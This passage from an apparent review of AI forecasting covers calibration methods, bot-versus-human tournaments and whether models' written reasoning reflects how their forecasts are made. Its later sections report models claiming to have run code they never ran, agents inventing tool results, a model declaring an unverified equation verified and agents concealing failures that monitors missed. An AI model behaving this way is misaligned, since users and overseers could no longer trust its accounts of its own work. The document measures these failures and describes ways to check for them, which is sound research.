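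LEAP was compared with other ways of using the same evidence on a subset of the tasks. The linear opinion pool averages probabilities, whereas LEAP multiplies likelihoods.

| Method | Tokens per task | Brier score | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| One call reads all the evidence | 5,733 | 0.269 | 0.184 |
| The same, with LEAP's starting probability | 6,521 | 0.251 | 0.151 |
| Mean of two such calls | 11,753 | 0.250 | 0.147 |
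| Linear opinion pool | – | 0.239 | 0.112 |
| LEAP | 11,508 | 0.206 | 0.088 |

A second call to the same model hardly reduced the error, even though it nearly doubled the number of tokens used. LEAP used about as many tokens as the two calls and had a much lower error.

Multiplication is valid only if the items are independent. Two articles that quote the same report should count once, so LEAP groups items by source and keeps one from each group. Without this step, the ECE rose from 0.088 to 0.158. Without the starting probability, it rose to 0.213, and the Brier score was worse than that of a single call given all the items.

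The calibration gain comes from one subset of the benchmark and one base model. On the full benchmark, LEAP improved the Brier scores of three of the five models and slightly worsened those of the other two. Some tasks require facts that an agent can find on the web, so they test research as well as forecasting.

LEAP worked, whereas a prompt for explicit Bayesian updates made forecasts worse when Schoenegger and colleagues tested it. That prompt had the model judge the evidence and do the arithmetic in one reply. LEAP uses a separate model call for each judgment and a program for the arithmetic. This may explain the different results, but the two experiments also used different models and questions.

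### Panels of simulated experts

Forecasters can also have a model play several experts and average their estimates. The Delphi method, which the research organization RAND developed in the 1950s, collects estimates from experts separately, shows them an anonymous summary of one another's reasons and lets them revise. In *Scalable Delphi*, Lorenz and Fritz (2026) replaced the experts with personas played by a language model.

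Lorenz and Fritz checked calibration on success rates that were already known. They had five personas estimate how often an AI agent had succeeded on a set of cybersecurity tasks, given the results of other agents, and averaged the estimates. GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1 had expected calibration errors of 1.6 to 4.1 percentage points across three benchmarks. Their average errors were 4.5 to 6.1 points, compared with 12 to 20 points for a forecast that repeated the other agents' average.

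The ECE is lower than the average error because estimates that are too high can cancel out estimates that are too low in the same bin. On the benchmark where GPT-5.1 had an ECE of 1.6 points, its typical estimate was off by 5.7 points.

Removing the names of agents and benchmarks reduced the correlation between estimated and actual success rates from 0.97 to −0.22 on one benchmark and from 0.92 to −0.40 on another. The personas also gave a plausible range for each success rate, but these ranges contained the actual rate only 39% to 80% of the time, depending on the benchmark.

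This is good evidence that a model can estimate a missing success rate when it has plenty of similar results to compare, but weaker evidence that it can forecast one-off future events. The calibration test also used only one round, without the exchange of reasons, so it can't show whether simulated discussion improves calibration.

### Bots against professional forecasters

Metaculus's FutureEval tournaments test complete forecasting systems, called bots, on questions whose answers nobody knows yet. A team of ten professional forecasters (Pros) answers some of the same questions. In the Spring 2026 tournament, Metaculus chose the ten bots for the opposing team by their scores on the questions the Pros did not answer, so luck on the shared questions could not influence the selection.

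Each team's forecast on a yes-or-no question is the median of its members' forecasts. The bot team's score is

100 × ln(bot team's probability for what happened/Pro team's probability for what happened)

A score of 0 means the teams did equally well, and a negative score means the Pros did better. If the Pros say 90%, the bots say 99% and the event doesn't happen, the bots lose 230 points. The score doesn't measure calibration separately, but a team that is often overconfident would find it hard to score well.

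| Tournament | Bot team's average score | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | About −6.5 to 6.0 |

The last interval is calculated from the p-value of 0.935 that Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* for the difference between the teams. If all the questions had been yes-or-no, a score of −0.26 would mean that the bots typically gave the actual outcome a probability 0.3% lower, in relative terms, than the Pros did. In the second quarter of 2025, the shortfall was 18%.

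The Summer result is compatible with a lead of about six points for either side, so it doesn't prove that the teams are equally good. Individual Pros still did better than most bots. In a ranking of individuals, they took the top four places and six of the top ten, down from nine of the top ten in Spring.

In Spring, the Pros had three days for each question and could read one another's forecasts and comments, while the bots had 90 minutes. These differences matter for comparing the Pros with the bots, but less for judging the accuracy of the bots' forecasts.

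### Why 274 bots did worse than ten

A team of all 274 bots in the Summer tournament scored −12.08, compared with −0.26 for the top ten. In Spring, Metaculus tried teams of many sizes. The best bot scored −4.51 alone, and teams of two to ten bots scored around −2, with differences among these small teams within the noise. Larger teams did worse, until the decline levelled off at about 50 bots.

Adding forecasts reduces noise, but most of the benefit comes from the first few. After that, each weaker bot mainly pulls the median towards its own errors. Suppose ten bots find an important news report and forecast 90%, while the other 264 miss it and forecast 60%, so the median is 60%. If the Pros also forecast 90% and the event happens, the 274-bot team loses about 41 points. It gains 139 if the event doesn't happen, but if 90% is the true probability, it loses 23 points on average.

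A median protects against a few wild forecasts, but not when most forecasters lack the same information. That is likely in these tournaments because more than 60 of the 173 bots in Spring belonged to Metaculus and used the same prompt, and most of those used the same news service.

For someone combining forecasts, this means choosing a few systems with good records on past questions rather than adding more just to enlarge the group.

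### Parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench

ForecastBench, a live benchmark, compares AI systems with superforecasters, people whose past forecasts were exceptionally accurate. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable in accuracy from the superforecasters' median forecast. The best system, from Cassi AI, had a p-value of 0.41 in a test of whether it was as accurate as that median. Systems from xAI and Google DeepMind had p-values of 0.14 to 0.16.

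Cassi's system breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent information and filters what it finds. Several models then make forecasts. The system is an ensemble, but instead of taking a fixed average of the forecasts, it uses another model to read the reasoning behind them and produce the final probability.

Half of the comparison uses "dataset questions", which software generates from records such as share prices and economic statistics. AI systems had already matched the superforecasters on these in May. The other half uses questions from prediction markets and forecasting sites. Cassi's system was the first named entry to rank above the superforecasters' median on those questions.

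The superforecasters last made forecasts for the benchmark in 2024, before any of these systems existed. The Forecasting Research Institute compares the two groups by statistically adjusting for question difficulty, and acknowledges that this adjustment becomes less reliable over time. It planned a new superforecaster round for fall 2026. The Metaculus comparison doesn't require this adjustment because both teams answer the same questions in the same period.

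Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' services and so has an interest in the answer, disputes the importance of the result in *Not So Fast*. It objects that some of the market questions, such as whether Messi would score more World Cup goals than Ronaldo, depend on statistics in much the same way as dataset questions do. It also objects that a system might copy the market price. The Forecasting Research Institute had itself reported a correlation of 0.994 between GPT-4.5's forecasts and market prices, and nobody had established how far the newer systems rely on those prices.

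If the system copied market prices, its score would be weak evidence of its own ability, especially on questions that have no market. The copying would not make its forecasts less accurate, though, and a user may be happy to receive a good market price.

Other results suggest that whether bots match human forecasters depends on the test. In Metaculus's Spring tournament, a bot called cassi ranked below all ten Pros on the shared questions, although its average score was close to that of the lowest-scoring Pro. In August 2026, bots held five of the top ten places in the Summer Metaculus Cup, which is open to the public. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026), who works with the AI forecasting company Preseen, considers such placings closer to exhibition results than to strict tests against human forecasters. But de Neufville, who thought in 2025 that bots could not compete with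 the best people, now thinks they are close.

### Did imagined futures help?

Systems that search for news, query strong models and combine several answers can now forecast about as well as skilled people. We can't tell from the tournament scores how much each part contributes, or whether any simulation of the future helped. Testing the effect of simulation would require removing that step from a system and leaving everything else unchanged.

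Surveys of bot makers provide weaker evidence that averaging helps. Metaculus received answers from 39 developers after the Fall 2025 tournament, and 86% of the 29 prize winners among them combined several forecasts. Averaging is therefore standard practice, but the winners also differed from other entrants in many other ways.

In Spring 2026, Metaculus correlated bots' methods with their average scores. The table gives the results for six strategies across 41 bots.

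| Strategy | Correlation with score |
|---|---|
| Checking similar questions or markets | +0.34 |
| Calculating base rates | +0.02 |
| Limiting how extreme a forecast can be | −0.03 |
| Considering future scenarios | −0.10 |
| Combining several forecasts | −0.19 |
| Pushing forecasts further from 50% by a formula | −0.30 |

None of these correlations was significant after correcting for the 33 features tested. With 41 bots, a correlation between about −0.3 and +0.3 could easily arise by chance. The negative correlation for combining forecasts is therefore no reason to stop combining them, particularly since Dai and colleagues found a benefit in direct comparisons. The correlation for scenarios neither shows that they hurt nor supports the idea that they help.

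Metaculus prompts its own bots to describe one scenario in which the answer turns out to be no and one in which it turns out to be yes, then to state a probability. Each bot generally does this five times and combines the results. Because all of these bots write the scenarios, comparing the bots with each other can't show how the scenarios affect the forecasts.

In this comparison, Metaculus ran eight models at both a standard and a higher reasoning setting, and all eight scored better at the higher setting. GPT-5.1's average score against the other bots rose from 4.6 to 11.3. The models may have used the extra reasoning to imagine possible futures, but they could equally have used it to check dates, compare sources or calculate base rates.

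## Whether the written reasoning reflects how the forecast was made

All eight models that Metaculus ran at two reasoning settings forecast better at the higher one, so writing more before answering can help. But this improvement doesn't establish that the text shows how a model reached its number. The model might work out its total as it narrates the simulation. Or its token probabilities might already favor a figure near 64% at the end of the question, in which case the thousand runs don't determine the number.

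According to *Position*, written reasoning is faithful if changing the factor described as decisive also changes the answer in the way the reasoning implies. Suppose a narrated simulation gives home advantage as the main reason for Mexico's 637 wins. If moving the match to a neutral stadium in the prompt doesn't lower the total, home advantage was not the main reason.

Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) ran several similar tests in *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*. Their models write out their reasoning and then state a probability, so the same doubt applies, although the models were not asked to narrate simulations. Most of the tests used Eternis-Forecaster 8B, a small model that the company Eternis made by training the open model Qwen3-8B to forecast. The prompts contain a question and usually a few news articles. One question was which court would hold the first hearing for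 a rapper charged with a terror offence (the answer was Westminster Magistrates' Court).

The questions are open-ended, so the model gives an answer and then states the probability that the answer is right. This confidence in its own answer can behave differently from a probability for a fixed yes-or-no event. The study is also partly a test of the researchers' own products, since they work at Eternis and the interpretability company Goodfire, and Goodfire's AI agent ran the experiments with human feedback.

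### Answers given before any reasoning

The most direct test is forced answering, which makes the model answer without writing any reasoning first. The software inserts an empty reasoning section after the prompt, followed by the marker that opens the final answer. Sarfati and colleagues did this with a larger model, Eternis-Forecaster 32B, and compared ten forced answers per question with ten given after written reasoning.

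The forced answer matched the most common reasoned answer on 67% of the 302 main test questions, and on 64% and 56% of the questions in two Al Jazeera sets. Stated confidence depended even less on the reasoning. Each question's average confidence was nearly the same with and without reasoning, with a rank correlation of 0.90 on the main questions and no consistent shift up or down.

Reasoning still raised accuracy by 1.9 percentage points on the main questions, and by less on the others. When the forced answer was wrong, reasoning switched to the right answer in 4% of cases and kept the same wrong answer in 72%. On two-thirds of the questions, reasoning raised the token probability of the answer that was already ahead. A vote over reasoned answers would therefore tend to be more extreme than a vote over forced ones, but only slightly more accurate.

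The spread of the forced answers predicted accuracy much better than whether the model reasoned. Sarfati and colleagues split the questions into thirds by how widely the model's token probabilities were spread over different answers. In the third with the least spread, the model was right 54% of the time without reasoning and 56% with it. In the third with the most spread, it was right 9% of the time without reasoning and 13% with it. Using a classifier based on this spread to determine when to skip the reasoning cut the number of generated tokens by 30% to 47%, with no measurable loss of accuracy.

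Forced answering shows that the model could reach most of these answers without the written reasoning. When the two answers match, the model may still have used the reasoning to work out its answer. A mismatch doesn't always mean that the reasoning changed the answer, because sampled answers vary anyway. Even at the lowest temperature tested, only 66% of the smaller model's reasoned answers to a question agreed with its most common one.

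These questions may also need less reasoning than most forecasts. When the articles contained the right answer, the smaller model gave it 86% to 94% of the time, compared with 26% to 33% when they didn't. Picking a name out of an article takes few steps. A forecast that depends on a long calculation might give quite different results on the same test.

### Reading confidence from inside the model

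Each layer of a language model turns every token of the text into a long list of numbers, called activations. A probe is a small classifier that takes these numbers as input and estimates something about the text or the answer, without changing the model.

Sarfati and colleagues trained probes to estimate whether a forecast would be right. They collected the model's answers to tens of thousands of past questions, used another language model to mark each answer right or wrong, and fitted the probes to these marks. Their preferred probe uses activations from layer 21 of the smaller model's 36 layers, taken near the end of the reasoning. It measures how the activations vary together across tokens, combines the measurements into a score z with learned weights, and converts z into a probability, 1/(1 + e^−z).

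They then compared this probability with the model's stated confidence on 3,020 answers to new questions. The probe had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.044, against 0.093 for stated confidence. Stated confidence was nearly calibrated below 50% but far too high above it. When the model stated 93% confidence, it was right 70% of the time, and when it stated 75%, it was right only 44% of the time.

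Sarfati and colleagues conclude that the overconfidence lies more in what the model reports than in what it internally represents. For this model, the difference between the two ECEs is weaker evidence for that than it appears. The probe and the stated confidence were equally good at ranking right answers above wrong ones. The probe's probabilities were better scaled, but it had learned that scale from thousands of known outcomes, while the stated confidence was not corrected at all. Applying Platt scaling to the stated confidence, fitted to the same outcomes, might have closed much of the gap.

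A separate experiment on competition mathematics did compare the probe with recalibrated stated confidence. In a version of Qwen3-8B trained to state its confidence well, recalibrated stated confidence had a slightly lower ECE than the probe (0.125 against 0.143), but the probe was better at separating right answers from wrong ones.

The evidence from two general-purpose models is stronger. The last two columns below show how often each method gave the right answer in a pair a higher probability than the wrong one.

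| Model | ECE, stated | ECE, probe | Pairs in order, stated | Pairs in order, probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eternis-Forecaster 8B | 0.093 | 0.044 | 76% | 76% |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 0.287 | 0.054 | 67% | 77% |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 0.255 | 0.102 | 69% | 78% |

Some of the GLM models' reasoning contained a draft answer or probability that the probe could pick up. With those cases excluded, GLM-4.5-Air's probe still ranked pairs better than the stated probability did, by 11 percentage points, while GLM-4.7-Flash's lead of 5.5 points could be chance. So in at least one ordinary model, the activations carried information about how likely the answer was that was missing from the stated probability. A recalibration formula could not recover this information, because it keeps forecasts in the same order.

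It is less clear what that information is. In the Eternis model, a probe that used only the prompt, before any reasoning, was about as good at ordering pairs as one that used the whole text. This fits the forced answers, but a probe could do equally well by detecting hard questions, such as those whose articles don't contain the answer, without measuring the model's confidence in its particular answer. Users of commercial chatbots can't use probes, which require access to activations, so their practical remedy is still to recalibrate forecasts against past outcomes.

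### Stated confidence and the spread of repeated answers

If a stated probability summarized the model's own range of answers, it should fall when the answers scatter more. Sarfati and colleagues tested this by collecting ten answers from Eternis-Forecaster 8B to each of 296 questions at each of ten temperatures from 0.2 to 2.0, or 29,600 answers in all.

As temperature rose, agreement with the most common answer fell steadily from 66% to 30%, and the average number of different answers per question rose from 1.9 to 3.5. Average stated confidence stayed near 50%. Accuracy stayed near 37% up to a temperature of about 1.6, then dropped to 33% at 2.0, where some replies no longer had a usable format.

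The stated confidence therefore did not track the spread. Accuracy hardly changed either, so confidence that fell from 66% to 30% would also have been misleading. *Position* defines calibration on a single question as a match between the stated probability and the share of repeated answers that are right, which can differ a great deal from the share that agree. By that standard, the stated confidence was wrong because it was about 13 points too high at almost every temperature, not because it ignored the spread.

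The same experiment shows that the share of agreeing answers to an open-ended question depends partly on the sampling temperature, so it can be a poor estimate of probability. The share was 66% at the lowest temperature and 30% at the highest, although the model's accuracy differed by only a few points. As a probability, the first figure is far too high. The second is roughly right, but only because that temperature happened to scatter the answers by about the right amount.

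### Removing evidence and planting it

Another test of the reasoning is to change the evidence and see whether the text changes along with the forecast. For 354 questions, Sarfati and colleagues removed one article at a time from the prompt, collected three answers from Eternis-Forecaster 8B to each version, and compared the average stated probability with the average for the full prompt.

This produced 1,303 comparisons, and the probability moved by more than 5 points in 460 of them. In 107 of those 460 (23%), the wording of the reasoning changed no more than it does between repeated answers to the same prompt. Across all comparisons, changes in wording correlated only weakly with changes in the forecast (rank correlation 0.22).

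The 23% may partly reflect chance. Sarfati and colleagues allowed for ordinary variation in the wording, but their 5-point threshold doesn't account for ordinary variation in the forecast. Suppose a single stated probability has a standard deviation of 6 points, a value assumed here for illustration. The difference between two averages of three would then have a standard deviation of 6 × √(2/3), or 4.9 points, and 31% of comparisons would pass the threshold even if removing an article had no effect. In the experiment, 35% passed. With a standard deviation of 2 points, which was typical of larger models in the cancer-trial study, almost none would pass by chance. But this small model often names different things when it answers the same question again, and its stated probability refers to whichever answer it has just named, so its probabilities may vary more than those of the larger models.

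In the 107 comparisons where the wording stayed the same, the estimate from Sarfati and colleagues' probe moved in the same direction as the forecast 79% of the time, so they describe the probe as a lie detector. If they ran the probe on the same sampled answers that produced the forecast, however, a chance shift would show up in both.

The opposite test added a misleading article to the prompt for each of 489 questions. Claude Sonnet wrote the articles and judged whether the reasoning mentioned them. The forecaster followed the article and cited it on 81% of questions, and mentioned it but did not follow it on another 15%. It followed the article without mentioning it on only 12 questions, or 2.5%.

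The two rates are not directly comparable, and an article is easier to mention when it is present than when it is missing. But the second test shows that written reasoning can accurately reflect how a bad forecast was made. The model treated almost any plausible article as strong evidence. A user who saw the article cited would know where the forecast came from, but would have to recognize that the article was false to discount the forecast.

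### Claims of computation that did not happen

A narrated simulation can also mislead readers about whether any program ran. The research group Transluce reported in April 2025 that a pre-release version of OpenAI's o3 claimed to have run code it had not run. Halstead and Westover describe similar behavior in the smaller o3-mini. They asked it for the result of a piece of code and insisted that it carry out the algorithm exactly as written, which it could not do. They argue that the model's private reasoning in such cases often reveals deliberate deception, whereas the reply alone could equally be read as a mistake.

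Users sometimes make the request in good faith. In the real conversations covered by *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants*, people asked chatbots to compile a program, test it or run it on a particular version of Python. Some chatbots replied that they couldn't. One replied, confusingly, that it could "run a simulation of the code in my environment" but not execute it in real time. If a chatbot has no tool for running code, that simulation is a prediction of what the program would print.

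*Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (Gurram, 2026) measured how often agents that do have tools report a result that no tool returned. Thirteen models answered questions by calling simulated weather, calendar, medical and shopping services, and step logs for the commercial models recorded which tools had run. Agents reported such results in 0% of runs for GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-7B, 11% for GPT-4.1 mini, 38.5% for Gemini 2.0 Flash and 42.5% for Hermes 3, a small open model. These figures are lower bounds because the automatic rule used to detect such cases missed about a third of those that a language-model judge flagged.

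Much of the problem came from the software around the models, which ended the task at any final answer. Models often wrote a tool request and a final answer in the same reply, so the software stopped before running the tool. This happened in 462 of the 469 runs in which a commercial model made no successful request. The answer then contained the result the model predicted instead of the tool's output, much as a narrated simulation does. Qwen2.5-14B called tools in 61% of runs with this setup, but in 93.5% with a standard interface for tool calls.

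In a small comparison with four OpenAI models, 11.6% of runs with real tools (web search, Python, a calculator and file reading) still ended in a confident answer without a successful tool call, compared with 13.8% of runs with simulated tools. The models in all of these experiments are now old, so the rates are weak evidence about current assistants.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) gives a newer comparison. Researchers had GPT-5.6 Sol write a new final reply to past ChatGPT conversations, then labeled the replies automatically. They estimate that it misrepresents completed work about 30% less often than GPT-5.5. When they checked the method against GPT-5.5's actual conversations, the estimated rates of misbehavior were typically off by a factor of 1.5, which is larger than the improvement. Comparing two simulated rates should cancel some of that error, but the 30% figure is still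 rough.

The problem persisted in GPT-5.6 Sol. During internal use, the model updated a research draft to say that an equation had been computed and verified when it had not. When challenged, it found that the script had assigned the known target value directly instead of calculating it from the integral. OpenAI reports that such behavior is rare, though GPT-5.6 Sol took seriously misaligned actions more often in coding work than its predecessor did.

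Reading a model's private reasoning does not reliably catch these claims. *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?* (2025) used 200 tasks with obstacles such as broken tools to study agents that conceal failures. OpenAI ran similar tests and examined cases that its monitor had missed. GPT-5.6 Sol wrote in its reasoning that its tools were unavailable, and in some cases that it planned to say so, but its final reply could still present unverified work as finished. GPT-5.5 more often wrote in its reasoning that it would answer as though the work had been done.

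### How a reader can check

A reply is poor evidence that a simulation ran. In Gurram's study, three people judged 100 answers by comparing them with a short description of each task. By majority vote, they accepted eight answers in which the agent had described a plausible result without using any tool. Code in the reply doesn't prove that a simulation ran either, because a model can write a correct program and then invent its output.

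A tool log is better evidence of how a forecast was made. It should show the program, when it ran and its output, and the total in the output should match the one in the reply. The equation in OpenAI's research draft shows why a reader also needs to check the code, since a script can run and still print a number that someone typed in. In a real simulation of the Mexico match, the program draws random numbers in a loop and counts the wins.

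| Check | What it can expose | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Find the run and its output in the log | An invented or altered total | A script that prints a preset number |
| Read the code | A preset total, or no random draws | Inputs that look reasonable but are wrong |
| Run it again with the same seed | A total that this program never produced | Wrong inputs |
| Run it again with a new seed | A total that does not depend on random draws | Wrong inputs |
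| Change an input | An input that has no effect | A poor model of the event |

Rerunning the program with the same seed and software should give exactly the same total, 637, while a new seed should give a slightly different one. Two independent batches of 1,000 matches, each match with a 63.7% chance of a Mexican win, should differ by at most about 42 wins 95% of the time. A user who has only the replies can still check how much the totals vary, but that is weaker evidence than rerunning the program.

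Changing an input tests whether the program responds sensibly. If the user sets the average number of goals to 1.3 for both teams, Mexico's share of wins should fall to about 37%. If the program still reports 64%, it isn't using its inputs.

Wrong inputs are easy to overlook when the program runs correctly. In another of Gurram's experiments, the software secretly replaced one detail in an agent's first tool call, such as London with Manchester. When the altered call ran without an error, the share of wrong answers rose from 26% to 71%. The agents could have noticed that the result was for the wrong city and repeated the call, but they seldom did.

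These checks are hard to automate. Gurram tested a monitor that withheld any answer containing a number that did not appear in a tool's output, but list numbering and parts of dates also triggered it.

### When writing is the calculation

There is a good argument that written reasoning can be part of how a model computes its answer. A model passes each token through a fixed number of layers, which limits how many sequential steps it can do per token. If a problem needs more steps than that, the model has to write down intermediate results, which then become part of its input for the next token. For such problems, the calculation depends on the written text, so deleting it should change the answer.

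The epidemic forecasts are a likely example, since all seven models that beat the equations used reasoning tokens. Programming is another. *Self-Execution Simulation Improves Coding Models* (2026) reports that models get better at coding when they are trained to work through a program's execution in text.

A model could carry out a small simulation this way if the prompt supplied random numbers and the reply worked through every match. Length is a simple check on whether it did. At 20 tokens per match, a thousand matches would take 20,000 tokens, so a model that gave a 300-token reply without long reasoning beforehand can't have worked through them all in writing.

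In *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024) provide early evidence that outcomes can depend on particular words in the middle of a text. They first had GPT-3.5 write one answer to a question, always taking the most probable token. Then they went back to each token, substituted every alternative with a probability of at least 5% (up to ten), and had the model finish the text 30 times from each. The share of continuations that ended in each answer showed how the likely outcome changed from one word to the next. This took about a million tokens per question, so they tested only 30 questions from each of seven tasks.

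One question required the name of an actress born on June 19, 1972. At first, the most likely answer was the correct one, Robin Tunney. At the 34th token, the model wrote "Mia", and from then on nearly every continuation gave the answer Mia Sara, another actress. If the model had written "Robin" there, most continuations would have given a different answer. Some turning points were less obvious. In one arithmetic problem, the final answer depended on whether the model opened a parenthesis.

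Such abrupt changes occurred in 63% of answers to a puzzle that asks for the last letters of four names, joined together, which requires the model to assemble its answer step by step. They occurred in 27% to 43% of answers to mathematics and knowledge questions, in 7% of short stories with two possible endings, and in none of the answers to a simple puzzle about a coin. So on six of the seven tasks, most answers had no abrupt change, which is broadly in line with the forced answers from the forecasting model.

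A turning point in the text can make the answer worse and leave a false impression of certainty. In the text about the actress, the correct answer was the most likely at the start, with about a 40% chance, but by the end the model was almost 100% certain of the wrong answer, Mia Sara. Similarly, if a narrated simulation mentions an injured Mexican striker in its first few runs, the total may reflect the injury as if it were a fact. Averaging separate calls recovers some of the uncertainty that a single reply loses, because some of those calls would not include the injury.

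GPT-3.5 is an old model that answered without private reasoning, and Bigelow and colleagues suggest that models with such reasoning may behave differently. But both methods would be easy to adapt to a narrated simulation. For forced answering, researchers would have the model give its total without describing any runs, then compare that with the total it gives after describing them. For the forking method, they would have the model write ten runs, change several Mexican wins to defeats, and let the model continue from there. If the total hardly changed, the written runs had little effect on it, whereas a large change would mean that it depended on them, and therefore on match results the model had made up.
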